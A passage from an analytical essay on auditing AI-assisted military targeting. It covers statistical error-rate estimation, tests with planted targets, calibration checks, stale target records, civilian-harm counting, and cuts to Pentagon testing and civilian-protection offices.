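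$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *z* is 1.96 for an interval that should contain the true rate about 95 times in 100. With 20 errors in 200, the interval runs from about 6.6 to 14.9 percent, or roughly 660 to 1,490 errors in the 10,000 recommendations. Auditing 800 recommendations and finding 80 errors would narrow it to between 8.1 and 12.3 percent, so four times the work halves the uncertainty. The total number of recommendations hardly matters. A sample of 200 is about as informative for 100,000 recommendations as for 10,000.

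A perfect result is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in 300 cases is

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

which is still about 5 percent when *p* is 1 percent. An audit that finds nothing wrong in 300 cases is therefore compatible with about 100 errors in 10,000.

A sample used to estimate a system's error rate has to include recommendations that reviewers rejected. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong, and reviewers reject 700 of the wrong ones and 1,300 good ones. The error rate would be 3.75% among the 8,000 approved recommendations, but 10% among all 10,000.

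| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and struck | 7,700 | 300 | 3.75% |
| Rejected | 1,300 | 700 | 35% |
| All recommendations | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

Auditors who looked only at completed strikes would conclude that the software is wrong less than 4 percent of the time. A commander might then decide it needs less review, and without review the strikes' error rate would rise to 10 percent. The auditors would also never learn that reviewers had rejected 1,300 real targets, the pattern that algorithm aversion would produce in the records. Completed strikes are also a poor sample because the explosion may have destroyed the evidence.

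Auditors need evidence the software didn't have. Otherwise they may repeat its mistakes, as the staff who checked the names Lavender generated could have done. Auditors should choose their sample after reviewers have made their decisions, because reviewers who know which cases will be examined will take more care with those.

Random audits are bad at finding missed targets. In the earlier example, 100 of the 100,000 objects were targets. The system flagged 1,089 objects and missed 10 targets among the other 98,911. Auditors who checked 300 of the unflagged objects would have a 3 percent chance of finding any of the ten.

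### Planting known answers

Testers can get around this by planting targets. They might park trucks under trees on friendly ground, or insert old images with known contents into the stream that analysts and software search. If the system finds 40 of 50 planted launchers, it misses about 20 percent of such launchers, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 11 to 33 percent. Airport security services test their X-ray screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into scans of real bags.

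A headquarters can test its review process by planting non-targets among the targets. It could take 50 buildings it has confirmed are schools, code them as barracks in a copy of the target database, and count how many its staff catch. This would have directly tested the weakness that led to the strike on the school in Minab. The test needs strict safeguards so that nobody ever fires at a planted target. It is safest to run it on a separate copy of the system that can't send orders, although staff who know they are using the copy may be more careful than usual.

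A test with planted targets measures only how well the system handles targets like them. If testers paint their decoys in last year's patterns, the test doesn't measure how well the system handles newer ones.

### Scores that can be checked

If the software gives confidence scores, auditors can test its calibration by grouping cases by score and comparing each group's score with the share of cases the software got right. About 100 audited cases per group are enough to reveal a large gap. If the software gives 100 cases a score of 0.9 and gets 80 right, the gap is 10 points. Sampling error is about 8 points either way, so the software is probably overconfident.

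Averages can hide serious errors in confidence scores. Suppose a system gives 200 detections a score of 0.8, and 160 of them are right. The score matches the overall accuracy exactly. But if 95 of 100 detections were right over grassland and only 65 of 100 over desert, the score was 0.15 too low for grassland and 0.15 too high for desert. A force that hasn't split the results by terrain will discover this only through mistakes after it moves from grassland to desert.

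The test also requires the original scores and inputs. An essay in Small Wars Journal proposes that contracts require tamper-proof logs of sensor and model inputs, and the scores would need the same protection. The essay also proposes that screens display the calibration error beside the score, for instance 92 percent confidence with an error of 15 points. The calibration error can only come from audited outcomes, so displaying it without an audit would make the problem worse.

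People's confidence also needs to be scored, but nobody can do that if "probable" means 60 percent to an intelligence analyst and 90 percent to the officer who plans the strike. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm required the Joint Staff to standardize such terms across intelligence and operations. The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), concluded that the Joint Staff's steps might not fully meet the plan's intent. The Joint Staff disputed this.

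### Why a low rejection rate is ambiguous

A headquarters can also log how often its reviewers reject a recommendation. If the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and reviewers reject a share *d* of the wrong recommendations and a share *w* of the right ones, then

$$\text{rejection rate} = e\,d + (1-e)\,w$$

The rate at which reviewers reject recommendations doesn't show how often the software is wrong. For example, two headquarters could each reject 200 of 10,000 recommendations, or 2 percent. At one, the software made 200 errors and the reviewers caught them all. At the other, it made 1,000 errors and the reviewers caught only 200, so they approved 800 wrong targets. If rejections fall after a software upgrade, the software may be making fewer errors or the reviewers may be checking less carefully.

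Reviewers may reject few targets because the software is accurate or because they miss its errors. Planting known errors among the targets can help distinguish the two. Suppose reviewers reject 2 percent of the software's own targets. If they catch only 20 percent of the planted errors and almost never reject a good target, the software's error rate is about 2 percent divided by 0.2, or 10 percent. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

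Review times are useful but easy to misread. An officer who approves a name quickly may already have studied the file for weeks, and one who knows the review is timed can leave a file open without reading it. Logged times would still settle some disputes. Officers told +972 Magazine and Local Call that they had spent about 20 seconds on each name Lavender produced, while Kahn and colleagues think the reports that reviewers had only seconds were probably wrong. The Israeli military could resolve this disagreement with timestamps, if it kept them.

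Sudden changes in how often reviewers reject targets are the most useful sign. If the rejection rate drops from 12 to 2 percent in the week that a headquarters triples its number of targets, and nobody has changed the software, the reviewers have probably stopped checking.

### Old records

The easiest way to prevent an error like the one at Minab is to have software check the age of every entry on a target list before anyone approves a strike. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, argues that armed forces should keep testing their workflows as well as their models, and this check belongs in the workflow.

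A check for outdated entries needs the date when somebody last observed the place, not the date when somebody last opened the file. Staff reviewed the Minab entry several times without updating it, and each review would have made it look current if the check had used the file date. A rule that blocks old entries also gives hurried staff a reason to renew dates without looking at a photograph. Even a recent photograph may not reveal that a building has changed hands if nothing changed outside.

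Auditors can estimate how quickly records become inaccurate by grouping them by age and checking a sample from each group. If 1 percent of entries under a year old are wrong, compared with 8 percent of those over five years old, analysts know to recheck the older ones first.

### Reports from outside

Relatives, doctors, journalists and monitoring groups find errors that sensors missed. To use their reports, armed forces need a way to receive them, strike records precise enough to compare them with, and people to investigate. Some reports will be mistaken or invented, and attacks with few witnesses may produce none. Villagers may describe a dead fighter as a civilian, and the military may count an unidentified civilian as a fighter.

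Two separate lists of incidents can give an estimate of how many neither contains. Suppose an army lists 40 incidents, a monitoring group lists 100, and 20 are on both lists. The army found 20 of the group's 100. If it found the same share of all incidents, its 40 are a fifth of the true number, so

$$N \approx \frac{40 \times 100}{20} = 200$$

The two lists together contain 120 incidents, and an estimated 80 more appear on neither list. The estimate assumes that the lists are independent. If the army mostly investigates what the group has already reported, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

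American practice falls well short of this. In May 2026, Admiral Cooper said the United States could not corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals in Iran. He knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties from 13,629 munitions, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents. When Airwars tried to submit evidence about the American attack on Venezuela in January, it learned that Southern Command had no way to receive it.

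Official counts are sometimes closer to outside ones. The Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, excluding deaths from its strikes on boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Airwars tracked reports of at least 224 civilian deaths in that year's Yemen campaign alone. The Pentagon's figure is about two thirds of that minimum, a much larger share than US forces have acknowledged in Somalia.

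### Who should do the checking

In Laos, the Seventh Air Force both directed the strikes and judged their results. Separating the two tasks means using assessors who report to a different commander and whose careers don't depend on the program's success. But these assessors can do little without access to information about the strikes. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which studies how to avoid harming civilians, tried to examine strikes from the 2025 campaign in Yemen, but a defense official told The Intercept that it was "boxed out". In Laos, the CIA had access to the secret figures and challenged them but could not make anyone act.

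A red team looks for flaws in its own side's plans or equipment by thinking as an opponent or a skeptic would. In targeting, it might argue before a strike that the supposed command post is a clinic. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, program managers can now acknowledge a red team's findings, declare the risk acceptable and deploy the software anyway. The article recommends giving red teams the power to block deployment, which it says cybersecurity teams already have, and telling battalion and brigade commanders in advance when they may switch off software that starts to behave erratically.

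A red team with the power to stop a program is also a target for pressure. If it reports to the program's manager, its members will soon learn which findings are unwelcome. A workable compromise would let a senior officer overrule the team, but only in a signed, written decision. The commander would keep control of the war, and an investigator could later see who accepted the risk.

Inspectors general can read classified records and interview officers, so they can carry out audits that journalists can't. The DoD Inspector General has announced an evaluation of whether American forces followed the six-phase joint targeting cycle in Southern Command's area, including in the boat strikes. But inspectors general can only recommend changes. In a May 2026 report on civilian harm, the inspector general recommended a plan to make sure the Pentagon complied with federal law. The Pentagon's policy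 chief said the plan was unnecessary, and the recommendation remains unresolved.

Legislatures can pass laws and withhold funding. After scandals over the M16 rifle and a failed antiaircraft gun, Congress created an independent weapons-testing office in 1983, which the Senate approved 91 to 5. But lawmakers depend on the executive for information. In August 2026, members of both armed services committees sent the Pentagon 26 questions about cuts to that office and complained that it had still not provided an analysis required by law (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

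### American testing and civilian-harm offices since 2025

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's testing office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that he expected to save $300 million a year and improve the forces' "lethality, readiness, and efficiency". The offices that work on civilian harm also shrank in the same period.

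| | Before the cuts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Testing office, authorized civilian posts | 126 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |
| Programs the testing office oversees | 265 | 173 |
| Civilian-harm staff, whole Pentagon | just under 200 | about two dozen |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |
| Central Command's civilian-harm staff | 16 | 1 |

The figures for the testing office come mainly from *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its breakdown by unit adds up to only 89 posts before the cuts, so the breakdown may leave some out. The review also includes the partial recovery to 45 posts, which the lawmakers' letter does not mention.

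GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. The office also lost its contractors from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which manages the Pentagon's central collection of raw test data, and went about two months without access to that collection. By February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programs being fast-tracked to the field. It isn't clear from the published totals whether Maven is one of them.

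The public can now see less of the results. The office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31, 2026. A month later, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had ended them. Congress has meanwhile required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job.

A different office oversees the responsible use of AI. It had filled 3 of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). By April it had yet to complete 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

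The civilian-harm program had problems before it was cut. The DoD Inspector General found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed 7 of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other 4. But the committee in charge had taken more than two years to settle which office was responsible for each task. The program was meant partly to correct the military's self-assessment, but according to the inspectors, the committee tracked progress in a tool that relied on offices to report their own. An official called the data incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff replied that it had checked the commands' reports against documents.

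After February 2025 the work largely stopped, and by the September deadline the Pentagon had not fully met any of the objectives. The Army ended funding for its red-team instructors and for a database that would have given every command the same form for reporting civilian harm. The database had been on schedule to open on October 1, 2025.

Senior officers had advised against ending the civilian-protection program. In early 2025 Hegseth asked the top commanders to choose between cutting 65 percent of its staff, keeping a small office in Washington and ending the program. Nine chose the 65 percent cut and two asked to keep everything, according to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command warned in a memo that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. The commanders had no obvious interest in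 slowing their own operations, so their testimony is more persuasive than that of the staff who lost their jobs. Critics have linked the cuts to the Minab strike, but no public evidence proves the connection.

In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief proposed rebuilding its civilian protection program with 70 full-time staff. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Bowman and Fadel, 2026) reported at the end of August that the Pentagon was still considering a partial restoration. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a decision since.

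The Center of Excellence has turned to software to make up for some of the lost staff. In an Army exercise, its prototype AI assistant cut the time needed to assess the civilian surroundings of an operation by 97 percent, so a ten-hour job would take 18 minutes. One defense official said a related tool in Maven gave civilians better protection. As with Maven's targeting, the published figure measures speed, and no figure has been published for how many schools or clinics the assistant misses.

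### Rules elsewhere

Other countries have made commitments, but few require anyone to measure an error rate. Kahn and colleagues cite a political declaration on military AI that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. It urges states to train users well enough to reduce automation bias, but it isn't binding and nobody inspects compliance. A draft text from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons asks states to detect and correct automation bias, but those talks don't cover software that advises a person.

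Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties, which do not include the United States, to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers decision-support software, and a legal review before purchase would not reveal errors that appear later. The European Union's AI Act imposes testing duties on many civilian systems but exempts military ones.

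A group of countries that works on protecting civilians in combat met at NATO headquarters in September 2026. Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States, which helped found the group, sent no delegation.

### Secrecy, pace and missing ground truth

Armed forces have a legitimate reason to keep some test results secret. If an enemy learns that a model misses 60 percent of the launchers under a certain kind of netting, it will use that netting. The need for secrecy justifies limiting who sees an audit, but not skipping it, since inspectors with security clearances can carry it out. The Pentagon could publish an overall error rate, with a definition of what counts as an error, and withhold the rates for each type of camouflage. It published unclassified summaries of weapons tests for decades. In February 2026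 the DoD Inspector General issued advice on targeting terminology and practices that is entirely classified, with no redacted version. Congress may be able to use it, but the public can't tell whether the Inspector General found a serious problem or a minor one with terminology.

Commanders may also object that a war leaves no time for audits. Small Wars Journal argues that skipping tests is slower in the end, because a deadly mistake would halt operations for months. The Iran campaign is evidence against that argument. Missiles hit the school in Minab on the first morning, and American forces still struck thousands of other targets over the next five weeks.

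Auditing a sample of recommendations takes little time and need not delay any strike. If each review takes two hours, ten auditors can check 200 recommendations in a 40-hour week, whether the software made 10,000 recommendations or 100,000. Auditing after the strikes can't save the people killed by the first errors, but it lets auditors warn a commander in the second week of a campaign instead of the second year. Software can check the age of records automatically before a strike.

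The lack of ground truth is the hardest objection to answer. Pfaff points out that an army can, at least in principle, check whether a vehicle was a tank and retrain the model if it wasn't. A prediction of what an enemy general intends may remain disputable even after the battle. A plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed even though it rested on a false correlation. Pfaff's remedy of judging people and software together by how well they adapt is sensible, but a staff that grades its own understanding can fool itself, much as the Seventh Air Force did.

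Auditors who can't settle every case can still report how uncertain their error rate is. For example, they might settle only 150 of 200 cases and find that 20 of those recommendations were wrong. The error rate for the whole sample is then between 10 percent, if all 50 unsettled recommendations were right, and 35 percent, if all 50 were wrong. Dropping the unsettled cases would give 13 percent, which is accurate only if they resemble the settled ones, and strikes on unidentified people in places nobody can visit probably don't. The range is wide, but a commander who sees it knows that better evidence on those 50 cases would be more useful than another thousand recommendations.
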